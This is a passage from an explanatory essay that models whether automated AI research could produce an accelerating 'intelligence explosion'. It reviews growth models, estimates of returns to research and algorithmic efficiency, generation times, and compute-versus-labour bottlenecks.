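Suppose AI takes over all the research and the first doubling of efficiency takes three months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With β = 0.4, that factor is 0.87 if λ = 0.6 and 1.07 if λ = 0.3.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 (r = 1.5) | λ = 0.3, β = 0.4 (r = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of second doubling | 2.6 months | 3.2 months |
| Length of tenth doubling | 0.9 months | 5.6 months |
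| Time to 32 times the starting efficiency | 12 months | 17 months |
| Time to about 1,000 times | 17 months | 42 months |
| Time to about 1,000,000 times | 22 months | 125 months |

In the first case, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would take only about 23 months in total, so efficiency would become infinite at that point. In the second case, the total time grows without limit and efficiency never becomes infinite.

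Here too, progress can be fast without accelerating. In the second case it fades, but efficiency still rises about a thousandfold in three and a half years. If λ were 0.41 instead of 0.6, r would be just above 1 and progress would accelerate, but only slightly at first. The first ten doublings would take 29 months, compared with 30 months at a constant pace, and efficiency would take 36 years to become infinite.

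### Why efficiency can't become infinite

In the accelerating case, the 34th doubling would take less than a day. By then efficiency would be more than eight billion times its starting level. If the original system took 50,000 chips three months to train, one chip could then train an equally good system in less than a minute, so the model would have stopped matching reality well before that point.

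The Jones model can't show where progress would stop, because each doubling gets harder by the same factor forever. Ord lists several possible limits. Neural networks may fall far short of the best possible algorithms, and silicon chips far short of the best possible hardware. Training data may lack the information that some skills require. Even a perfect reasoner would need outside data, as Benthall argued, and it couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead. An explosion might stop at any of these limits, so two explosions need not end at the same level.

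### More researchers or better ones

The model also assumes that λ stays the same however many researchers there are. At λ = 0.6, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast, so a doubling that used to take three months would take 33 minutes.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this sort of extrapolation implausible. No number of engineers joining a robot factory today could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, and probably repeat this several times.

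Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research labour people can use productively at once. Better tools raise it, for example an accurate simulator of the factory or software that coordinates teams of AI agents. What happens next depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

- If it keeps up with the growth of the research staff, the usual result still holds.
- If it rises more slowly than the staff but faster than the technology being improved, growth still explodes, but later.
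- If it rises only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation can make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Hardly anyone has studied which of these is most likely, though Trammell expects automated research to cause an explosion. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, which could raise the ceiling a lot, but only once. But copies of the same AI share its weaknesses, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. Researchers could measure the ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

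A related objection is that having more researchers can't always make up for their having less ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that, in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, the lead author of OpenAI's first GPT papers. The paper's own model separates efficiency, which lets a company run more AI researchers, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do.

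This objection could make an explosion either less or more likely. The standard model may overstate what efficiency can achieve, but it also leaves out the possibility that AI researchers become more intelligent. Ord says the model really describes a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could work on its own intelligence as well as its efficiency.

### Acceleration without an infinity

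In the Jones model, any growth that keeps accelerating reaches infinity on a particular date. Ord shows that this is only because the model makes the rate of progress a power of A. If we allow any rule dA/dt = f(A), we can find the time to infinity by adding up the time that each small gain takes:

time to infinity = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level to infinity

If this integral is finite, A goes to infinity in a finite time. For example, if f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the integral is 1, so A goes to infinity as time approaches one unit.

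With f(A) = A × log A, the integral is infinite, so the curve has no asymptote, but it still outgrows every exponential. The curve is a double exponential, A₀^(e^t), where A₀ is the starting level. A system that starts at 2 squares its level at equal intervals, reaching 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536.

This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from one another. Ord admits that this would require narrow conditions, which might easily fail to hold if researchers duplicate work or problems get harder. But this kind of growth becomes much more likely once we include the time needed to build each new system.

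### Generation time

AI self-improvement happens in steps that may last months, because an AI that finds a better training method doesn't benefit from it until someone has trained a successor. The noise also rises in steps when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, although the rise seems smooth. If they are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, which is how long the sound takes to reach the microphone.

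If each generation of AI adds the square of its own level, a system starting at 1 goes through levels 1, 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. The levels rise extremely fast but are finite after any number of generations. If the same growth happened continuously, the system's level would become infinite after one unit of time.

Reaching infinity by a given date therefore takes infinitely many generations, and they fit before that date only if the generation time shrinks quickly enough. If the first takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the last, all of them fit into a year. But if the nth generation takes 6/n months (6, 3, 2, 1.5 and so on), the total time grows without limit. Ord proves that no amount of progress per generation can make up for this. If infinitely many generations do fit, improving by the same small amount each time is enough to reach infinity.

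How long each round of a self-improvement loop takes depends on what the AI is improving. Ord estimates that it could take decades to replace extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the most advanced chips, and months to design better pretraining, the main stage of training a language model. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work in steps, in seconds. But the fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so they probably run out of improvements soon unless the model itself gets better.

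Faster thinking could shorten the rounds. In a model from 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers taking over the job of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the researchers then think twice as fast and finish the second in one year, the third in six months, and so on. In the model, speed becomes infinite after four years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that speed doesn't have to double each time. It still becomes infinite in a finite time if the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

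Engineers would still have to build factories and make the new chips. Software improvements avoid that delay, and Forethought suggests that better algorithms could gradually shorten experiments and training runs. Ord expects every method of shortening them to reach a minimum time eventually.

For example, suppose each generation is 1.5 times as capable as the last. The first takes six months, and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. Capability at first grows 2.25-fold a year. Growth accelerates for about four years, until the generation time reaches its minimum. Capability then grows exponentially, at 130-fold a year, until it approaches a ceiling.

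Ord considers a path like this quite plausible. Although it has no asymptote, it would still be hard to react to. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, developers would make a decade of progress every year.

It would also be hard to tell from early data where growth was heading. If capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would never reach infinity in a finite time, though some people might conclude from the early months that it would. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would show how much faster the process could still become.

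### When AI does only part of the research

So far, AI has supplied all the research labour. Cunningham and colleagues consider the more general case, in which human researchers and experiments also matter. They ask when AI progress would become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep speeding up even if human labour, hardware and other outside inputs stopped growing. Their condition multiplies three elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent:

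return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to efficiency > 1

The first factor is r. The other two, multiplied together, give the percentage increase in research effort from a one per cent gain in efficiency. If AI does all the research, and only the number of AI researchers matters, one per cent more efficiency means one per cent more effort. Those two factors then multiply to 1, and the condition becomes r > 1, as before.

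Suppose r is 1.5 and a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds only 0.4 per cent to total research effort, because people still do much of the work. The product is 0.6, so acceleration can't sustain itself. For the product to pass 1, the same gain would have to add at least 0.67 per cent. If r is 0.75, it would have to add more than 1.33 per cent, which is possible only if AI researchers become better as well as more numerous.

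This condition avoids some of the trouble with measuring intelligence. If a new capability scale doubles the third factor, it halves the second, so their product stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the product of all the factors is currently below 1 but rising.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that when companies share improvements, a whole field can become self-amplifying even if no single company is. Suppose there are three companies, and a one per cent gain at any of them leads to a further 0.6 per cent gain at that company and 0.3 per cent at each of the others. Each company's gains would shrink from round to round if it worked alone, but with sharing, each one per cent gain leads to further gains that add up to 1.2 per cent, so progress speeds up. A field may therefore become self-amplifying more easily if ideas spread as quickly as Hanson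 expects.

### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

The abilities that speed up AI research may not be the ones that matter in the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues call the first narrow capabilities and the second broad capabilities. An AI could become very good at shortening training runs while hardly improving at running a hospital, and the research loop would still accelerate because it needs only the narrow capabilities.

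They consider acceleration in some areas more likely in the near term than acceleration across the board. Those areas would probably also include mathematics, games and much of programming, where software can check answers easily. Broad capabilities might lag because they need data that nobody has collected. An AI researcher might still discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

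A measure of capability can even become infinite while broad ability changes little. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If the system becomes perfectly reliable at one kind of task, that time becomes infinite, although the share of those tasks it gets right has only risen to 100 per cent. It may still be unable to do other kinds of work.

AI may also speed up only some parts of AI research, which would cause temporary growth spurts. Suppose training requires two processes, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only the second. The overall gain can't exceed twofold, because the first process still needs as much compute as before. Making the second process ten times as efficient already gives a 1.8-fold gain, so progress would look explosive for a while and then stall until AI could improve the first process too.

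A burst of progress can also end because an algorithm is already close to its limit. If a program uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, further work can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where tests take few resources, as in making a trained model run faster, and less with new model designs, which take many resources to test. Early acceleration in the easy parts is therefore weak evidence that the whole process will keep accelerating.

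### Hardware and revenue

A company whose software loop is too weak to sustain itself could still accelerate by getting more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add two kinds of feedback to the model. In the technological feedback, AI helps engineers design better chips, which can run more AI researchers, who improve both software and chips. In the economic feedback, AI produces goods and services, and people invest some of the income in more chips and research.

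In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the strengths of the loops are added together. A software loop with a strength of 0.7 would fade on its own. But if revenue adds 0.2 by paying for more research compute and another 0.2 by paying for training compute and data, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates.

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive in their model if AI does just 13 per cent of tasks in every sector of the economy, and that 8 per cent is enough to double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research has about ten times the effect of automating one in producing ordinary goods, because diminishing returns have been much weaker in hardware than elsewhere. In one simulation where AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, output becomes infinite within six years.

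These figures depend on the generous assumption that slow human work never becomes a bottleneck for automated work. For example, a drug company might design a thousand times as many medicines but still have to wait for doctors to test them. Extra AI workers would then add less and less, and growth would slow. Davidson and colleagues show that automating new tasks quickly enough could prevent this. They also warn that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to reach dramatic growth.

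The hardware and revenue loops are also slower than the software loop, because people have to build factories, power stations and data centres. Over several years, these loops could speed up self-improvement that would otherwise fade, but they can add little to a takeoff that lasts only a few months.

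## Are improvements to AI getting harder to find?

Researchers can estimate the returns to research effort, r, by comparing how fast AI software improves with how fast the effort behind it grows. If both double every year, r is 1. Neither rate is easy to measure, so estimates of r contain errors from both.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers measure software progress by how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older one. Suppose a 2023 model reached some test score with 100 units of training compute and a 2025 model reached it with 4. Efficiency rose 25-fold in two years, or fivefold a year. A developer who still uses 100 units in 2025 gets a model that would have taken 2,500 units with 2023 methods, so its effective compute is 2,500 units.

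*The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho for the research group Epoch AI, collects the main estimates of how fast AI training is becoming more efficient. The usual starting point is a 2024 paper in which Ho and colleagues found that pretraining efficiency triples every year. Aaron Scher, a second team under Ho, and Parker Whitfill and colleagues all published estimates in 2025. In February 2026, Ho guessed that the efficiency of the whole training process increases tenfold each year.

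| Estimate | Covers | Gain per year | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | pretraining | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | mostly pretraining | 3× | 2–40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | mostly pretraining | 6× | 2–50× |
| Scher, 2025 | mostly pretraining | 20× | 2–200× |
| Ho's guess, 2026 | all training | 10× | 2–50× |

The differences compound. Over four years, a threefold annual gain multiplies efficiency by 81 and a tenfold gain multiplies it by 10,000.

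The ranges are wide partly because developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and partly because of how the estimates are made. The simplest method is to choose a level of capability and track how much compute models need to reach it, but each trend line often includes only a handful of models, so one unusual pair can distort it. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. At that pace, efficiency would rise an implausible 240 million-fold in a year.

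The alternative is to fit a statistical model to compute, capability and release date together. Ho's version assumed that all developers have equally good software at any given time, which is false. Whitfill argued that dropping this assumption could reduce the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth of its original value.

Comparisons between particular models give lower and steadier figures. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Ho calculates from this that training efficiency improved 2- to 5-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

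These comparisons mostly leave out post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. Early reasoning models gained roughly another factor of ten on some science and mathematics tests. But developers can tune a model to do well on tests without making it much more useful, so benchmarks may exaggerate progress. Efficiency has probably improved several-fold a year, but the evidence doesn't support a more exact figure.

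### A few changes that pay off at scale

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If software efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3's software should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. But both models are transformers, and Ho doubts that the differences in their design could explain so large a gain.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues offered one explanation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). As Ho describes the study, they used various amounts of compute to train transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time. They compared how much compute each needed to predict text equally well. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient at 30 times that amount.

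The advantage therefore grows with the size of the training run. Extrapolating to 10²³ operations, the scale the study treats as the frontier, gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. Most of that gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers and from "Chinchilla rebalancing", a better way to divide compute between making the model larger and training it on more text. The other changes the team examined added little, and their benefit did not grow with scale.

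The transformer would have given a developer with a fixed 10¹⁵ operations a one-time efficiency gain of a factor of 6.3. If the developer's compute had kept growing, the same idea would have raised its efficiency every year, and someone who measured only the yearly gains might mistake them for a series of new discoveries.

Ho calculates that the study implies progress of 2.23 times a year at the frontier. Cunningham and colleagues cite 2.5 times a year for the frontier and only 1.5 times for small training runs. They think the evidence shows conclusively that the usual measure, which assumes the same gain at every scale, is wrong. Ho is more cautious because the largest experiments used 10¹⁸ operations, and the frontier figure extrapolates across five more powers of ten. The experiments are good evidence that some gains grow with scale, but much weaker evidence of how large those gains are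 in the biggest models.

If AI researchers had to work with a fixed stock of chips, this dependence on scale could matter a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a simple formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and capability in this example is the square of min(A, T), the smaller of the two. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Improving the algorithms to 1,000 doesn't raise capability while compute stays at 100. If compute also rises to 1,000, capability becomes 1,000,000. In this case, automated researchers would soon find algorithms that they had too little compute to use fully.

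But researchers may have found so many improvements that help most at large scale because growing compute made those the ones worth looking for. If so, the historical pattern is a poor guide to research on fixed hardware, where they could search for methods that suit small training runs, as university laboratories already do. How much they would find is uncertain. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and test.

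### Better data counted as better algorithms

The other explanation for the missing factor is data. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most "algorithmic" progress comes from better data. Developers used to train models on largely unsorted web pages. They now filter the text, choose the mixture carefully, and add material that other models have written for the tasks the developers care about. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

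DistilBERT, a small language model trained on the outputs of a larger one called BERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance and took 3 per cent of the compute to train. The usual way of measuring efficiency would count this as about a 33-fold gain, but it leaves out the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT could not have been made. Copying from a larger model reduces the compute needed for existing abilities, but does much less to improve the best models.

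Ho thinks data explains recent progress better than scale does, because models improved in the year before the essay even though training compute grew little. But some estimates that try to exclude models trained on other models' outputs still find very fast progress, so data may not account for all of the gap either.

How hard it is to keep improving training data depends on the kind of data. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering web text gives a one-time boost. But developers are only beginning to learn how to build good reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and error, and AI could help design them. Ho raises the possibility that better environments alone could drive a software intelligence explosion, without any new network design.

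### Falling productivity in other fields

The best-known evidence that research gets harder comes from outside AI. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared the growth of research effort with the resulting progress in several industries. As Chan, Winter and colleagues summarise in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), computer hardware, agriculture and drug development needed substantially more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress.

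Recalcitrance therefore rose in all three fields, but self-improvement would fade only if each doubling of performance took more than twice as much effort as the one before. Forethought reports an r of about 7 for computer hardware, so each doubling took only about 10 per cent more effort than the last. Chip research got steadily harder, but if all the researchers had been AIs running on the improved chips, their numbers would have grown much faster than the difficulty.

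Forethought acknowledges that the figure of 7 may be too high. The figure also measures research effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. Chan and colleagues point out that r would be lower if only labour grew, as would happen in a software intelligence explosion.

### Estimates for software

In 2024, Ege Erdil and colleagues surveyed the methods for estimating r. Forethought lists central estimates from Epoch AI for five kinds of software. The last column of the table converts each value of r into the ratio of the research effort needed for one doubling of efficiency to that needed for the doubling before. If this ratio is above 2, research by the software itself would slow down.

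| Field | r | Cost of each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 1.2× |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 1.5× |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 1.6× |
| Linear programming (optimising under constraints) | 1.1 | 1.9× |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 2.4× |

Forethought gives most weight to computer vision, the closest of these to modern AI, where estimates of r range from 0.8 to 2.4. It then adjusts upwards, based on judgement rather than measurement. Better post-training and running models faster multiply the gains from better training, which might double r, and new abilities that efficiency measures miss might double it again. After these adjustments, its best guess for r is 1 to 4.

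Forethought then lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware. Researchers may have been picking the easiest improvements at each scale of compute, then finding new easy ones as compute grew. If compute stopped growing, only the harder ones would be left.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives newer estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Ho and Whitfill used the number of papers published in each field to measure research effort, and compared its growth with the growth in efficiency. Chan and colleagues report central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Language models had the highest central value and the only 90 per cent range entirely above 1, from 1.07 to 3.21.

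The number of papers is a poor measure of research effort. The transformer uses residual connections, which owe much to work on computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves that work out. Counting every vision paper would overstate the effort, since most have nothing to do with language. The measure of output is also crude, because Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of progress and had to assume that the rate was constant.

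The average estimate of λ also looks too high. Over the three fields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but duplicated work should keep the increase below twofold. Some of the progress credited to researchers probably came from the growth of compute over the same years.

λ also affects how fast progress would speed up. Chan and colleagues calculate that with these values and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months, full automation would make progress ten times as fast after about 17 months. If λ were 0.6 and r stayed the same, this would take about 37 months.

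Ho and Whitfill tried a second method that uses OpenAI's inputs instead of papers. From late 2022, the company's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Efficiency meanwhile tripled, which makes r about 0.94:

r = ln 3 / ln 3.2 ≈ 0.94

The logarithms turn yearly multiples into growth rates. This method leaves out everything OpenAI learned from academics and competitors. If their research effort grew more slowly than OpenAI's, the true r is higher.

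A fixed stock of chips would lower all these estimates of r. If compute supplies two-thirds of research effort and stops growing, extra AI researchers add only to the remaining third. In the simplest model, r falls to a third of its value, so the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6. The result depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments, which can't be determined from Ho and Whitfill's data.

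Faster software progress would have the opposite effect. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold and effort grows as before, r roughly doubles. But Ho isn't sure that progress was already so fast in the years the estimates cover. After weighing both corrections, Ho considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than before, though still possible. Ho puts the chance of the extreme case, in which software improves 100,000-fold in a year, at roughly 15 per cent.

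These estimates may also measure the wrong thing. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running a model, but nearly all the data are about the cost of training one. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Cheaper hardware explains part of that fall, but r could still be quite different for running costs than for training costs.

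### How close is AI to sustaining its own acceleration?

These estimates of r describe what would happen after full automation. To judge how strong the feedback is now, Cunningham and colleagues put rough values for two of the three factors into their condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

The return to research is about 1, because efficiency and the inputs to research both roughly tripled each year. For capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many benchmark results into one score per model. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. That leaves the number nobody has measured well, which is how much research effort one more ECI point adds:

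1 × 6.5 × gain in research effort per ECI point > 1

The loop sustains itself only if a gain of 0.065 points adds at least 1 per cent to research effort, or about 15 per cent for a whole point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

Claude Opus 4.8 is also 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which is less than 15 per cent.

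The next table repeats the calculation for other productivity gains. The third column shows the product of the three numbers when r is 1, and the last column shows the r needed to bring the product up to 1.

| Productivity gain over 16 points | Gain per point | Strength of the loop if r = 1 | r needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 3% | 0.16 | 6.2 |
| 2× | 4% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 4× | 9% | 0.56 | 1.8 |
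| 10× | 15% | 0.94 | 1.1 |

With a fourfold gain, an r of 1.8 would be enough to reach the threshold, and 1.8 is within the range of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. The conclusion that AI is below the threshold therefore depends partly on which r is used.

However, Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It comes from people's impressions of their own work, and labour is only one input to research. An engineer who writes code four times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

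The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) gives a more sceptical estimate in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*. He expects AI to keep improving very quickly by the standards of other technologies, but argues that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In the table's terms, its current strength would be 0.1 to 0.2, which corresponds to a productivity gain of about 1.3 to 1.6 times.

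Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate the strength of the loop, using what companies spend. Older research on the trade-off between training and running models implies that one ECI point is worth about as much as 15 to 30 per cent more AI workers. The effect on total research effort depends on the share of the research budget spent on running those workers, which no company publishes. If the share were 10 per cent, the strength of the loop would be 0.1 to 0.2, the same as Naam's range. For the strength to reach 1, the share would have to be at least half.

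AI agents also seem to run out of easy improvements sooner than people do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress almost stopped after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed, and their returns fell much more slowly. This is only one optimisation task, and newer agents may keep making progress for longer.

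The main reply to Naam is that the loop is getting stronger. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, so an average over past models understates how much the newest model adds. Suppose the first 8 of the 16 points had raised productivity from 1 to 1.3, and the last 8 from 1.3 to 4. The average would still be 9 per cent a point, but the first 8 would have added 3 per cent each and the last 8 would have added 15 per cent each, which is the threshold.

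OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI presumably finds the models useful if it gives them this much compute, and under the spending method, a larger share strengthens the loop. But it also means research effort has grown faster than was assumed in the calibration. If efficiency gains haven't sped up to match, r is below 1.

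Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, cite a calibration that Naam's opponents might also use, and conclude that the gains from newer systems are "likely approaching" the threshold. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR has since estimated that Anthropic's models progressed about as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace, mostly thanks to AI. Progress could accelerate that much with a feedback loop well below the threshold, because compute and staff were also growing.

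## Could shortages of compute, data or time hold AI research back?

If AI could do the work of expert AI researchers, a large company would soon have more AI researchers than it could keep busy. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On a set of research tasks, AI models wrote about 500,000 tokens per run, with each run lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower.

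But researchers usually can't tell by thinking alone whether a change to a model will help, so they have to train models with and without the change and compare them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. About half of the company's compute that year went to research and training. If 20 million AI researchers shared that half for their experiments, there would be about 23 of them per chip.

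### How well can labour replace compute?

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) analyses the problem with a formula that economists use for factories and whole economies, the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour, and each equals 1 today. The weight α represents how much compute matters relative to labour, and Forethought sets it to 0.5. The exponent ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 the inputs are perfect substitutes, so enough researchers could make up for any lack of chips. When ρ is below 0, a shortage of either input limits the pace of progress, however much there is of the other.

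Suppose ρ is −0.2 and compute stays at 1. The compute term inside the brackets is then always 0.5. The labour term is 0.5 × L^(−0.2), which shrinks from 0.5 today to 0.2 with a hundred times as much labour, and to 0.03 with a million times as much. With unlimited labour it disappears, leaving

Y = 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 0.5^(−5) = 32

So no number of researchers could make progress more than 32 times as fast as it is today. The ceiling depends heavily on ρ:

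| ρ | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with 1,000,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| −0.4 | 3.9× | 5.6× | 6× |
| −0.2 | 6.0× | 24× | 32× |
| −0.1 | 7.7× | 109× | 1,024× |
| 0 | 10× | 1,000× | none |

Sceptics at Epoch AI who doubt a software intelligence explosion cited a study of American manufacturing that implies a ρ of about −0.4. Estimates from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings between about 2 and 100.

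A ceiling on the pace doesn't rule out a lot of fast progress. Suppose software efficiency doubles every six months today, and unlimited AI labour immediately makes progress 32 times as fast. The next doubling then takes six days. Suppose also that each doubling takes 1.32 times as long as the one before because ideas still get harder to find, as in the earlier example with β = 0.4. The first twelve doublings take about 16 months and make software about 4,000 times as efficient. The thirteenth takes more than five months, so progress is almost back to its old pace.

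### Is an AI company like a factory?

Forethought doubts that estimates from factories apply to AI research. Those estimates typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, but automation could raise it by a factor of thousands or millions. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range.

Estimates of ρ also tend to be higher over longer periods. Charles Jones, whose growth model was discussed earlier, suggested in 2003 that businesses need time to invent methods that suit a new mix of inputs. AI researchers who think quickly might reorganise their work in days or weeks. In principle, they could even replace an experiment by doing all its arithmetic in their heads, so labour can replace compute completely in the extreme case. This would make no sense in practice, because the researchers run on chips too.

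Factory data also measure the effect of adding workers rather than improving them. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. If that is right, better staff alone could speed up progress by as much as the manufacturing estimate allows for unlimited labour. But the figure comes from only eight people, guessing about something none of them has seen.

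Forethought finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. With abundant labour, a company could design each experiment more carefully, stop failing ones early, use smaller models and optimise all its code. A washing machine factory has few comparable options. Some ways to improve AI may also need little compute, such as writing better software around an existing model, and a company needs only one of them to work. This argument is reasonable but rests on judgement rather than measurement, and Forethought accepts that a sceptic could simply believe the ceiling is low.

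Forethought's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, so a shortage of compute would slow an explosion only in its late stages. That may be slightly too optimistic, because the difference between those two values appears fairly early. With a thousand times as much labour, progress is 32 times as fast at ρ = 0 but only 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2. Forethought gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. Ho's estimate of 15 per cent for a similar event is near the bottom of that range.

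### Do experiments have to grow with the largest models?

The calculation so far assumes that a fixed stock of chips means a fixed number of experiments. Forethought argues that this is wrong, because better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a model of a given ability takes half as much compute to train, the same chips can train twice as many such models. Labour and the number of experiments would then both grow.

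This works only if small experiments remain informative. Suppose a company has 1,000 units of research compute, its largest training run takes 100 units, and a test is reliable only if it uses at least 1 per cent as much compute as that run. Each test then takes one unit, so the company can run 1,000. Doubling the efficiency of its algorithms doesn't let it run more, because it will use the better algorithms in its largest run too. That run will still take 100 units, so a reliable test will still take one.

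In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which description fits AI companies. They gathered figures on staff, wages, chip prices and compute at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek for various years from 2014 to 2024, and looked at how the companies' mix of compute and staff changed as relative prices changed. They used this to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is the percentage by which the ratio of compute to labour rises when labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and there is a ceiling.

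When they measured compute directly, they estimated σ at 2.58, which means that a fixed amount of compute would put no ceiling on research progress. When they instead measured the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, the estimate was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is within the margin of error of 0, at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

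The two versions give different results because they use different prices, which moved in opposite directions. Computing became cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, as we would expect if compute can replace people. But the largest training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. The companies kept paying for such experiments instead of replacing them with more staff, which suggests that staff were a poor substitute.

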